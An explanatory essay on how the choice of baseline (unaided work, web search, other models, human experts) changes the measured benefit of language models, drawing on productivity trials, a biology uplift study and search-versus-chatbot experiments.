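# What to compare a language model against when measuring its benefit to a person

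## Why a model's benefit depends on what it is compared with

A language model is a computer program that answers questions, drafts documents and carries out other tasks when instructed in ordinary language. Employers want to know whether it makes their staff more productive. Researchers who study misuse want to know whether it would enable someone to carry out a dangerous task they could not otherwise manage. Both are asking how what happens when a person has the model differs from what would have happened without it. Researchers can observe the first but only estimate the second, and to do so they must decide what "without it" means. Their choice can change the measured effect of the model from a gain to a loss.

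In an invented example, a tenant wants to know whether a court would enforce a clause in the tenancy contract that lets the landlord keep the deposit if the tenant leaves within the first year. The tenant could guess, search the web, ask a language model, ask a rival model that is also free, pay a solicitor, or go to a free legal clinic. Each option has a made-up value to the tenant in pounds, after subtracting any fee and the value of the time it takes.

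| What the tenant does | Net worth to the tenant | Benefit of the model against this alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses unaided | 20 | 70 − 20 = +50 |
| Searches the web | 55 | 70 − 55 = +15 |
| Asks the model | 70 | |
| Asks a rival free model | 75 | 70 − 75 = −5 |
| Pays a solicitor | 40 (advice worth 140, less a fee of 100) | 70 − 40 = +30 |
| Goes to a free legal clinic | 130 | 70 − 130 = −60 |

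The model gives an identical answer, worth 70, in all five comparisons, but its benefit ranges from a gain of 50 to a loss of 60. Although the solicitor gives the best advice of anyone in the table, the fee cancels most of its value. The model's answer is worth 70 less than the solicitor's advice before the fee, but the tenant is 30 better off with the model once the fee is counted.

The calculation in the last column is the same in each row:

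benefit = worth with the model − worth under the baseline

Both terms are net of time, money and risk. Risk here means the expected loss from acting on a bad answer. If a source is wrong one time in ten, and acting on its mistake would cost the tenant 200, the assessor subtracts 20 from the worth of asking it. An assessor who subtracts the solicitor's fee but forgets the hour the tenant spent checking the model's answer is comparing a net figure for the solicitor with a gross figure for the model.

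Because the benefit is the model's value minus the baseline's, changing the baseline changes any model's benefit by exactly the gap between the two baselines. Web search is worth 35 more to the tenant than guessing, so the model's benefit drops from 50 to 15 when search replaces guessing as the baseline. People who disagree about the benefit may therefore agree entirely about the model. The choice of baseline does not affect the gap between two models if both are compared with the same one, so the rival stays 5 ahead in every row. A baseline is thus needed much more for judging whether a model helps than for judging which of two models is better. The baseline affects percentages more than it affects differences. A gain of 50 over a guess worth 20 is a 250% improvement, while a gain of 15 over a search worth 55 is an improvement of about 27%. A weak baseline inflates the percentage in two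 ways, because it increases the gain and reduces the number the gain is divided by.

The effect of anything, including a language model, depends on what it is compared with. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, a paper that set out the standard statistical account of cause and effect, Holland (1986) wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." In his model, a unit *u*, such as a person, can receive a treatment *t* or a control *c*, and *Y* is the outcome that interests the researcher. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Because this expression always includes *c*, someone who states an effect without naming *c* has still assumed one, and the reader has to guess which.

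Real data can show the same reversal as the tenant's table. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings and found that clinicians with a model's help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. A hospital would keep the partnership if it compared it with unaided clinicians, but not if it compared it with the model alone. Khosravi and Huo therefore measure the gain over each alternative separately, and consider a joint arrangement worth keeping only if it beats both. One arrangement met this standard in a coding benchmark that they also reanalysed.

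A model's benefit also depends on what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's standalone value from its marginal value, which is the value it adds to the information a particular person already has. In the paper's example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a human expert and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. On those figures, a patient whom the expert flags has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the system errs independently of the expert and flags the same patient, the chance rises to about 83%. If the system reads the same X-ray and repeats the expert's errors, its flag leaves the chance at 6.5%. The expert then gains nothing from the system, although it could still help someone who can't read an X-ray. Testing the system on its own would not reveal this difference.

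### Counterfactual, baseline, control condition and uplift

Writers on this subject use several words for the second term of the subtraction, and the words do not mean the same thing.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person and the same task if the model had not been available or used. It is a fact about that person, though nobody can observe it. If a tenant would have walked to the legal clinic without the model, going to the clinic is that tenant's counterfactual, whatever other tenants would have done.

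A *baseline* is the alternative an assessor compares the model with when stating its benefit. The assessor can choose a baseline that differs from the counterfactual, for good reasons or bad. *Baseline* also commonly means a measurement of the same people before an experiment starts, and the two meanings are easy to confuse in published results.

A *control condition* is the comparison group inside one experiment, typically a randomised controlled trial (RCT). It stands in for a baseline and may represent it badly. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms, using "baseline" for the reference point by which readers compare results across studies or over time. The counterfactual, the baseline and the control condition can all differ for one tenant. The counterfactual is the clinic, the baseline is web search, which a newspaper uses to report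 the model's benefit, and the control condition is the browser and twenty minutes that the study behind the report gave its control group.

*Uplift* is the change in a person's performance that access to AI causes. This change can be zero or negative, but the word presupposes an improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect" as its main label. The paper also reports that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, which compares two models and does not involve human performance.

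### What a randomised trial settles

The tenant can ask the model or not ask it. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same tenant at the same moment, so nobody can observe the benefit itself. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We can see the child's test score at the end, but not the score the same child would have got on the old course. Sometimes an assumption gets around this problem. A person who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure of knowing both outcomes, because the room seems unlikely to have changed in between. But a tenant who has read the model's answer cannot go back to not having read it, so trying one option and then the other doesn't work here.

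A trial avoids the problem by estimating an average effect instead of the effect on each person. Suppose researchers recruit 400 tenants who have the same question about their deposits. A computer randomly assigns each tenant to use either the model or a web browser with no AI in it. The researchers value every tenant's result in the same way, average the values within each group, and subtract the browser group's average from the model group's. If the model group averages 70 and the browser group averages 55, the estimated average effect is 15.

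Because the tenants were assigned at random, the browser group's average is a fair estimate of what the model group would have averaged with browsers. Subtracting it from the model group's average therefore estimates the model's benefit over a browser. If the tenants had chosen for themselves, the more confident or better informed might have favoured the model, and the difference could then have partly reflected their own advantages. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug trials, explains that randomisation avoids systematic differences between the groups in any variable that could affect the outcome, including variables nobody has thought of. The groups can still differ by chance, but this matters less as they grow.

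The effect is still an average, so an effect of 15 could mean that every tenant gained 15, or that half of them gained 50 and the other half lost 20.

None of this shows whether a browser was the right thing to give the second group. The same procedure, run just as carefully, would have produced a gain of 50 if the researchers had left those tenants to guess, and a loss of 60 if they had sent them to the legal clinic. All three trials would be sound, but each would estimate a different quantity, and the quality of the randomisation could not show which one a given reader needs.

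FDA guidance on clinical trials calls the choice of control group "always a critical decision" because it affects what anyone can infer from the result. The guidance allows researchers to compare a treatment's results with what would have happened to patients without it, or with what would have happened with another treatment that is known to work.

An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health agreed unanimously that the most important consideration in choosing a comparison group is how well it fits the trial's main purpose (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). Researchers often use a group that gets no treatment to find out whether a therapy works at all. They use routine care or a competing therapy to find out whether it improves on what patients could otherwise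 have. The panel observed that many disputes over comparison groups are really about which of these questions the trial should answer. Changing the group to satisfy a critic can leave the original question unanswered.

Small differences between control conditions matter too. Freedland and colleagues cite pooled analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people who got no treatment, or a placebo, improved more than people on a waiting list. The same therapy would therefore look better against a waiting list than against no treatment. The panel also describes a trade-off that has no clean solution. Routine care is realistic but varies between patients and clinics, while a condition designed for the trial is uniform but may not resemble anything patients would ever meet. A trial of advice for tenants would involve the same trade-off. Left to themselves, some tenants would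 search the web, some would ask a friend and some would give up the deposit, so their average result might not describe any of them.

Studies of language models have the same difficulty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes a common control group in safety research as people with basic internet access and no AI assistance. It warns that this design leaves "many degrees of freedom" and may not reproduce the risk baseline that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify and justify the control condition, and provides a template sentence for reporting findings, with a blank after "compared with".

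Researchers and evaluators have compared models with five main alternatives. The first is unaided work, in which the person does the task without AI, though usually with whatever other software and references they have. The second is ordinary tools, meaning the web search, reference works and specialist programs the person would use if there were no language models. The third is a human, who may be a leading expert or the best available human, meaning the most capable person who could help at that time, place and price. The fourth is another model, such as a free rival or an earlier version of the same system. The fifth is the next-best option, which is whatever this particular person would have chosen if the model had been unavailable, including not doing the task.

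## The person's own work without AI as the baseline

Most trials of how language models affect productivity compare people working with AI to people, often the same ones, working without it. This baseline is appealing because little changes except the tool. When a programmer does some jobs with a model and similar jobs without one, the programmer's skill, the kind of work and the reasons for doing it stay the same, so the model is the most likely cause of any difference in the results. By contrast, when a tenant asks a model instead of a solicitor, the skill behind the advice, the price and the wait all change.

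The comparison also shows whether a person would do better with a tool, which is usually what they want to know when deciding whether to use it. Comparing the tool with a leading expert doesn't show this if the person can't hire one.

Researchers can compare each person with themselves by randomising tasks instead of people. They collect many tasks from each person and randomly choose which ones the person may use AI for.

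### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

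Each programmer listed tasks they already wanted to do on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up the longer ones so that most would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Other field studies count lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for instance by writing wordier code. Because the METR programmers finalized their lists of jobs before the coin flip, AI could not add jobs to the count or split one job into several. It could still lead someone to do a job more thoroughly than planned, but programmers who said this had happened showed a smaller slowdown than the rest.

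The programmers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. Where they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues defined the effect as a proportional change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

S is negative for a speedup and positive for a slowdown. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the AI-allowed group had by chance received slightly harder jobs, judging by the programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take without AI. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for those forecasts, jobs took 19% longer with AI allowed. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the data fit anything from a negligible slowdown to a serious one.

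Almost nobody had expected a slowdown. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the work | −20% | 80 |
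| Measured | +19% | 119 |

After finishing the work, the programmers were still off by 39 minutes in every 100. Their forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for those without, so they could tell a long job from a short one. They misjudged the difference AI made, however. A programmer who has just finished a job with AI knows roughly how long it took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without AI.

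The trial measured time, but work also takes effort. Some programmers told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Someone might reasonably accept being slower if the work is easier, so the loss of time may or may not be a loss overall.

The result also reflects early-2025 tools. The programmers did most of the jobs in February and March of that year, and by early 2026 METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had then.

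#### What "disallowed" left in place

The baseline in this trial was the work professional programmers did on disallowed jobs, where they could not use generative AI, including any autocomplete that runs on a language model. They still had their usual code editors, simpler autocomplete and search engines, even though some search engines use AI behind the scenes. Other contributors typically reviewed their finished work, as they did on the allowed jobs.

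In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, the programmers used no AI on about 16% of the jobs where it was allowed, and they broke the rule by using it on 3 of the 54 jobs where it was not. The 19% is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, rather than of using it on every job.

Long familiarity with the code made this baseline hard to beat. Before the coin flip, the programmers rated how much experience they had with each type of job and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on the jobs they knew well and could do from memory. Someone who has maintained a project for years knows where a change belongs and which odd-looking line must stay because older software depends on it. The model's suggestions didn't reflect that knowledge, so the programmers spent time checking and repairing its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions.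 By contrast, one programmer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a project's workflow, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

Becker and colleagues caution that each of these comparisons within the trial rests on too few jobs to prove anything on its own. They examined 21 factors and think that five, including familiarity, probably contributed to the result. The economist Anders Humlum discussed the result with Rogelberg (2026) in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*. He suggested that if experienced workers already do their main task well with their existing methods, that may not be the task to press them to use AI tools for.

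#### A baseline that AI use can weaken

Another explanation is that the programmers had not yet learned to use the tools. Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post that 56% of them had never used Cursor before, and argued that AI-assisted programming takes longer to learn than most people expect. The trial offers only weak evidence either way. The programmers did not visibly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only one who had initially reported more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, but another programmer later told the researchers that he also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks lowered the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero.

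Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied to Willison that it's "just plain hard to figure out what the right baseline should be." He wrote that recruiting heavy users of AI would have created a different problem, because they might have become worse at programming without it. The measured speedup would then be larger even if their work with AI had not improved.

Suppose a programmer takes 100 minutes to do a job without AI and 90 minutes with it, a saving of 10%. After two years of relying on AI, the programmer needs 125 minutes to do the same job without it and still needs 90 with it. The saving is now 28%, although the programmer works no faster with AI than before.

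Both figures use the person's own unaided work as the baseline, and which one to use depends on the question. A manager considering cancelling the firm's subscription next week should use the 125 minutes, because that is how long the programmer would now take without AI. Someone who wants to know whether two years of AI have made the programmer more productive should use the 100 minutes.

### How skill changes the baseline

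Customer support shows more clearly how much the baseline depends on the person, because thousands of people do similar work and firms measure the results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents who answered customers' online questions about a large firm's business software. The firm gave them an assistant, built on an OpenAI GPT model, that suggested replies during each chat, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents received it on different dates, so the results of those still waiting showed what would have happened without it.

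The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience working without it.

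A difference in baselines can produce this pattern even if the assistant gives everyone equally good suggestions. Suppose those suggestions would let any agent resolve 2.6 problems an hour. An agent who manages 2 without them gains 30%, while one who already manages 2.6 gains nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think something close to this happened. The assistant seems to have learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others, and the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. Gains were also largest on relatively rare problems, where agents had the least practice.

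An average benefit of 15% doesn't describe what either novices or veterans gain, and it would change if the firm employed a different mix of the two. A company full of beginners could report twice the benefit from the same assistant.

The study also bears on Rush's worry about skills, but its evidence points in the opposite direction. When the assistant sometimes broke down, agents had to write their own replies. They were still more productive during these outages than before they had the assistant, particularly those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely. They had apparently learned from it, so an experiment that switched it off for a day would have understated its benefit. In Rush's case, a similar experiment would overstate the benefit.

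Skilled workers do not always gain less from AI than others. They may in customer support, where *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found signs at Alibaba that AI can disrupt the way top performers work. But in programming, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues in which only experienced programmers became more productive, even though they used AI for 27% of their code and less experienced programmers used it for 37%.

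One likely reason is that skill affects how well a person does both with and without the model. An experienced person does better without it, which leaves less to gain, but may also do better with it, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A new support agent can usually see whether a suggested reply makes sense, but a new programmer may not see that a piece of code will fail next month. Where mistakes are hard to spot, being able to judge the answers can matter more than having room to improve, so that the people who do worst without the model gain least from it.

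### The same workers at an earlier date

Researchers often cannot randomise who gets the tool, because a company has already given it to everyone. They can still compare each worker's output with the same worker's output before the tool arrived. This controls for differences between people, but not for other changes over the same period.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

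Other things besides each developer's use of AI changed over the same period. The company had told everyone that it was counting pull requests. Developers worked about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If the company had compared only the two monthly averages, it would have attributed the effects of all these changes to its developers' AI tools.

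He et al. used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI tools from other changes over time. Developers started using AI in different months, and some never did. For each developer who started, the researchers compared the change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the developer's output has multiplied by 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a 25% increase.

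By this measure, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The 2.09 and 1.46 figures come from the same developers and pull requests, but 2.09 compares the developers only with their own past, while 1.46 also subtracts what was happening to everyone around them.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. Productive developers may use AI more, in which case their productivity explains some of the apparent gain from accumulated use. The method also excludes any benefit from AI that reached everyone in the same month, such as automated review. After the last of three major model releases, only 36 developers were working without AI, so there were few colleagues left to compare with. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that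 they cannot narrow the range with their data.

Neither number accounts for the added spending or review work. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled over the study.

AI helped much more with newer code, as the METR trial would suggest. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. Gains were similar from junior to principal engineers, but managers, many of whom had previously written little code, gained 86%.

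Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, made a similar comparison among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They measured each developer's weekly activity against that person's own average over the 11 weeks before adopting an AI tool. They subtracted the change in a similar developer's activity over the same weeks of the previous year. They went back a year because many people who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately, which would have inflated the baseline and understated the tools' effect.

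Demirer and colleagues counted several kinds of output. After developers adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, they made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions made available to users. The researchers attribute these smaller increases to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in how much people used them. The baseline is the same throughout, so to interpret a claim that AI nearly tripled developers' output, a reader needs to know what the researchers counted as well as what they compared it with.

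Some percentage gains also look large because the baselines were small. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The least active had been making about 0.4 commits a week and the most active about 20, so the gain was roughly one extra commit a week for the first group and 13 for the second.

People may also take up a new tool just as they are getting busier, and a before-and-after comparison would then count work they were going to do anyway as a benefit of the tool. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with two products that contain no AI coding tool. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and by 23% after they began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Some of that may be real help from the products, but even if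 none of it was, these increases are far too small to account for a 180% rise in commits. They do suggest more caution about the 30% rise in releases, which is much smaller and comes from the minority of developers who were publishing releases before they adopted AI.

### Whether anyone would otherwise work unaided

The main objection to this baseline is that few people would otherwise work without help. Without the model, the tenant would probably search the web, a support agent might ask a colleague, and a programmer who lost one AI assistant would open another. For these people, the gain over unaided work overstates what they would lose if the model disappeared. The baseline can also be hard to measure because some people refuse to work without AI. When METR repeated its trial in late 2025, many programmers declined to take part for this reason.

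Defenders of this baseline can reply that people in the trials went without the AI but kept their other tools and usual ways of working. METR let participants use search engines and ordinary software, and the support agents who were still waiting for their AI assistant did the job as the firm had always organised it.

Supporters of this baseline can also point out that assessors must compare AI with no AI to see what AI as a whole contributes. Suppose two free models each give the tenant an answer worth 70, and the tenant's own guess is worth 20. Each model has a benefit of zero compared with the other. An assessor who made only those comparisons would conclude that neither model helps anyone, even though the tenant would be 50 worse off without both.

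People's ability to work without AI also changes more slowly than the other baselines, which makes it easier to compare a result from 2023 with one from 2026. A rival model may improve several times in a year, and the benefit measured against it shrinks each time. The unaided baseline can still shift, because using AI can make people better or worse at working without it, as Rush's remark and the support agents' outages show.

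The argument for this baseline is convincing for a school or an employer deciding whether to permit AI at all. It is much less convincing for a firm that already pays for one model and is considering another, because its staff will use AI either way. The baseline also depends on what other help the trials left in place. METR's programmers had a search engine and five years' knowledge of their code, and the trial cannot show how much of their speed without AI came from each.

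## Web search and other ordinary tools as the baseline

Someone who loses access to a language model still has a search engine, video sites, an online encyclopedia and perhaps a shelf of manuals. The case for using these tools as the baseline is that people had them before language models, so a model should be credited only with what it adds to them. An assessor who credits the model with its whole gain of 50 over the tenant's guess includes information the tenant could already get free online.

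Comparing against web search matters most in research on misuse. A model that explains something dangerous adds little to the danger if the first page of search results explains it equally well. A government deciding whether to restrict the model wants to know what a malicious person could do with it that they could not already do with a browser. Similarly, an employer's staff can already search the web, so a subscription to the model buys only the improvement over search.

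### A laboratory trial with an internet control

The best-documented trial of this kind comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do the work and which materials to ask for.

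Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. For the first group, they blocked language models on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. The second group could use the same websites and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Before the assignment, everyone took four hours of training in how to use models.

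The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A difference of one person could easily be chance, and with so few successes the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

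Success rates were higher with models on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On the task that came closest to significance, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

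Hong and colleagues also analyzed the five tasks together and estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at about 85%. They chose this method after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The result suggests that models in mid-2025 probably helped novices more than the internet alone did, but were unlikely to have tripled their chances of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

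When participants named the resources that had helped them most, YouTube came first in both groups, ahead of any single model. The researchers suggest that video demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text. If the control group had worked without the internet, the trial would have measured the combined effect of videos, websites and models, and a careless reader could have credited the models with what people learned from the videos.

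### Adding a model and substituting one

The Active Site trial compared the internet plus a model with the internet alone, so it measured what the model adds to the internet. Other experiments give people a model instead of a search engine, which tests the model as a replacement for search. Reports often describe both designs as "AI versus search", even though they measure different things.

Suppose the tenant has a second question, about the deadline for reclaiming the deposit, and that deadline changed last month. A search finds the official page, which is worth 60. The model's answer, which gives the old deadline and some useful background, is worth 30. The values for the first question stay the same.

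| What the tenant has | Is the clause enforceable? | What is the deadline? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 55 | 60 | 115 |
| Model only | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Both, using the better one each time | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Both, but always relying on the model | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two benefits are:

benefit of adding = worth with search and the model − worth with search

benefit of substituting = worth with the model alone − worth with search

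A careful tenant gains 15 when the model is added to search and loses 15 when it replaces search. The difference of 30 is the value of keeping search alongside the model. A trial that replaces search with a model can therefore find harm even when the same people would have gained from having both.

An extra tool can worsen a person's results, even though it never worsens the best result they could get. A tenant who always relies on the model ends up 15 worse off than without it, even though the search engine is still available. A trial that adds a model therefore measures both how good the model is and how well people judge when to use it.

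The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A malicious person who gets a model still has a browser, so studies of misuse should normally compare web search plus a model with web search alone. For a company replacing its website's search box with a chatbot, the relevant comparison is between those two tools. Most people partly add chatbots to web search and partly substitute them for it. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Yet people who adopt chatbots also make fewer web searches, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The same thing happened in Active Site's study, where the model group also had internet access but searched less than the internet group because participants used models in place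 of some searches.

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, made both comparisons in one experiment. They asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from several thousand listed on Ticketmaster. One group had ordinary filters and a simple search box, a second had only a chat with a language model, and a third had the filters and a search box with a model behind it. Participants could win tickets to the event they chose, and they reported how much it was worth to them through a procedure in which honesty is the best strategy.

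Adding the model to the ordinary tool made no significant difference on any measure, but replacing the tool with the model made people worse off. People with both tools valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with only the chat, and the chat-only group spent 26% longer searching. The loss was mostly among people browsing without a particular event in mind. People looking for a specific artist, venue or team did equally well with only the chat.

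Filters show people what kinds of event exist. Without them, participants asked for things that were not in the catalogue or searched too narrowly, and after the effort of writing prompts they often picked one of the first suggestions. A more advanced model did not help. But all three groups used the same catalogue, so the model could not add knowledge that the filters lacked. The result is mainly about chat as a way of searching, and it may not apply to a tenant who needs something explained.

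### Faster answers and unnoticed errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a language model as a full replacement for web search. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two cars in each of five tasks. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each task had a correct answer. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences, gave no links and could not hold a conversation.

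The first four tasks compared popular cars. For the last one, the researchers deliberately chose a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, because it confused the seats-up and seats-down figures.

| | Search engine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the task chosen to mislead the model | 93% | 47% |
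| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the first four tasks, people with the model were about as accurate as people with the search engine and took half the time. On the last task, more than half of the people with the model chose the wrong car. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked it a single question before deciding, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and followed it. Nobody who received a wrong answer checked it. The 11 people who broke the problem into four or more simpler questions all got correct information and chose correctly.

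The researchers chose the error, so the experiment shows what happens when the model errs but not how often it does. If one task in ten were like the last one, and accuracy were equal on the rest, people using the model would make about 5 more wrong choices in every 100 and save nearly two minutes per task. That may be worthwhile for someone choosing a restaurant, but probably not for someone buying a fleet of vans.

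People using web search also did better than the researchers had expected. Finding two measurements for each of two cars might have taken four queries, but many people found websites that already listed the figures side by side. The baseline therefore included comparisons that other people had published.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make errors easier to notice. They gave 120 people a tool built on the older GPT-3. In the highlighted versions, figures appeared in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less when generating the text. On a task designed to produce a doubtful first answer, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when high-probability figures were also shown in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the warning and asked again.

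Highlighting raised accuracy, but this experiment had no search group, so it can't show whether a model with highlighting matches a search engine. The tools also date from spring 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind and often link to their sources, which would change how often people encounter errors. People's readiness to accept a fluent answer without checking it may change more slowly.

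Even an accurate summary may teach people less than the search it replaces. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning*, reported seven experiments in which people learned about a topic from a model's summary or from ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Those who used summaries gained shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser, less original and less likely to be adopted by recipients. This happened even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people who follow links learn more because they have to find and combine the information themselves.

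A tenant who needs one fact about a deposit loses little by skipping that work, but a trainee solicitor who will have to explain the law to clients for years may lose a lot. An experiment that scores only the first answer would record the same benefit for both.

### AI summaries in Google's results

Google now puts a summary written by a language model, called an AI Overview, above or among many of its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested what these summaries add to a page of links. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer and paid them to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google.

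The control group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For a third, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. Comparing the first two groups shows what the summaries add to the links, while the third group's setup comes close to replacing the results page with a model.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), a commentary on the revised results, reports that overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites 0.62 times on average when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when they saw it, a reduction of about 40%. The share of searches ending without such a click rose from 54% to 73%. People did not search more or less often. When the researchers later switched the groups, the effect reversed.

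The choice of comparison also matters when measuring how AI Overviews affect clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) had already found that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But the searches were different, and Google may show overviews mostly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen used an extension to hide overviews from one group and recorded when Google would have shown one, so they could compare the same kind of search in both groups. On searches that triggered no overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

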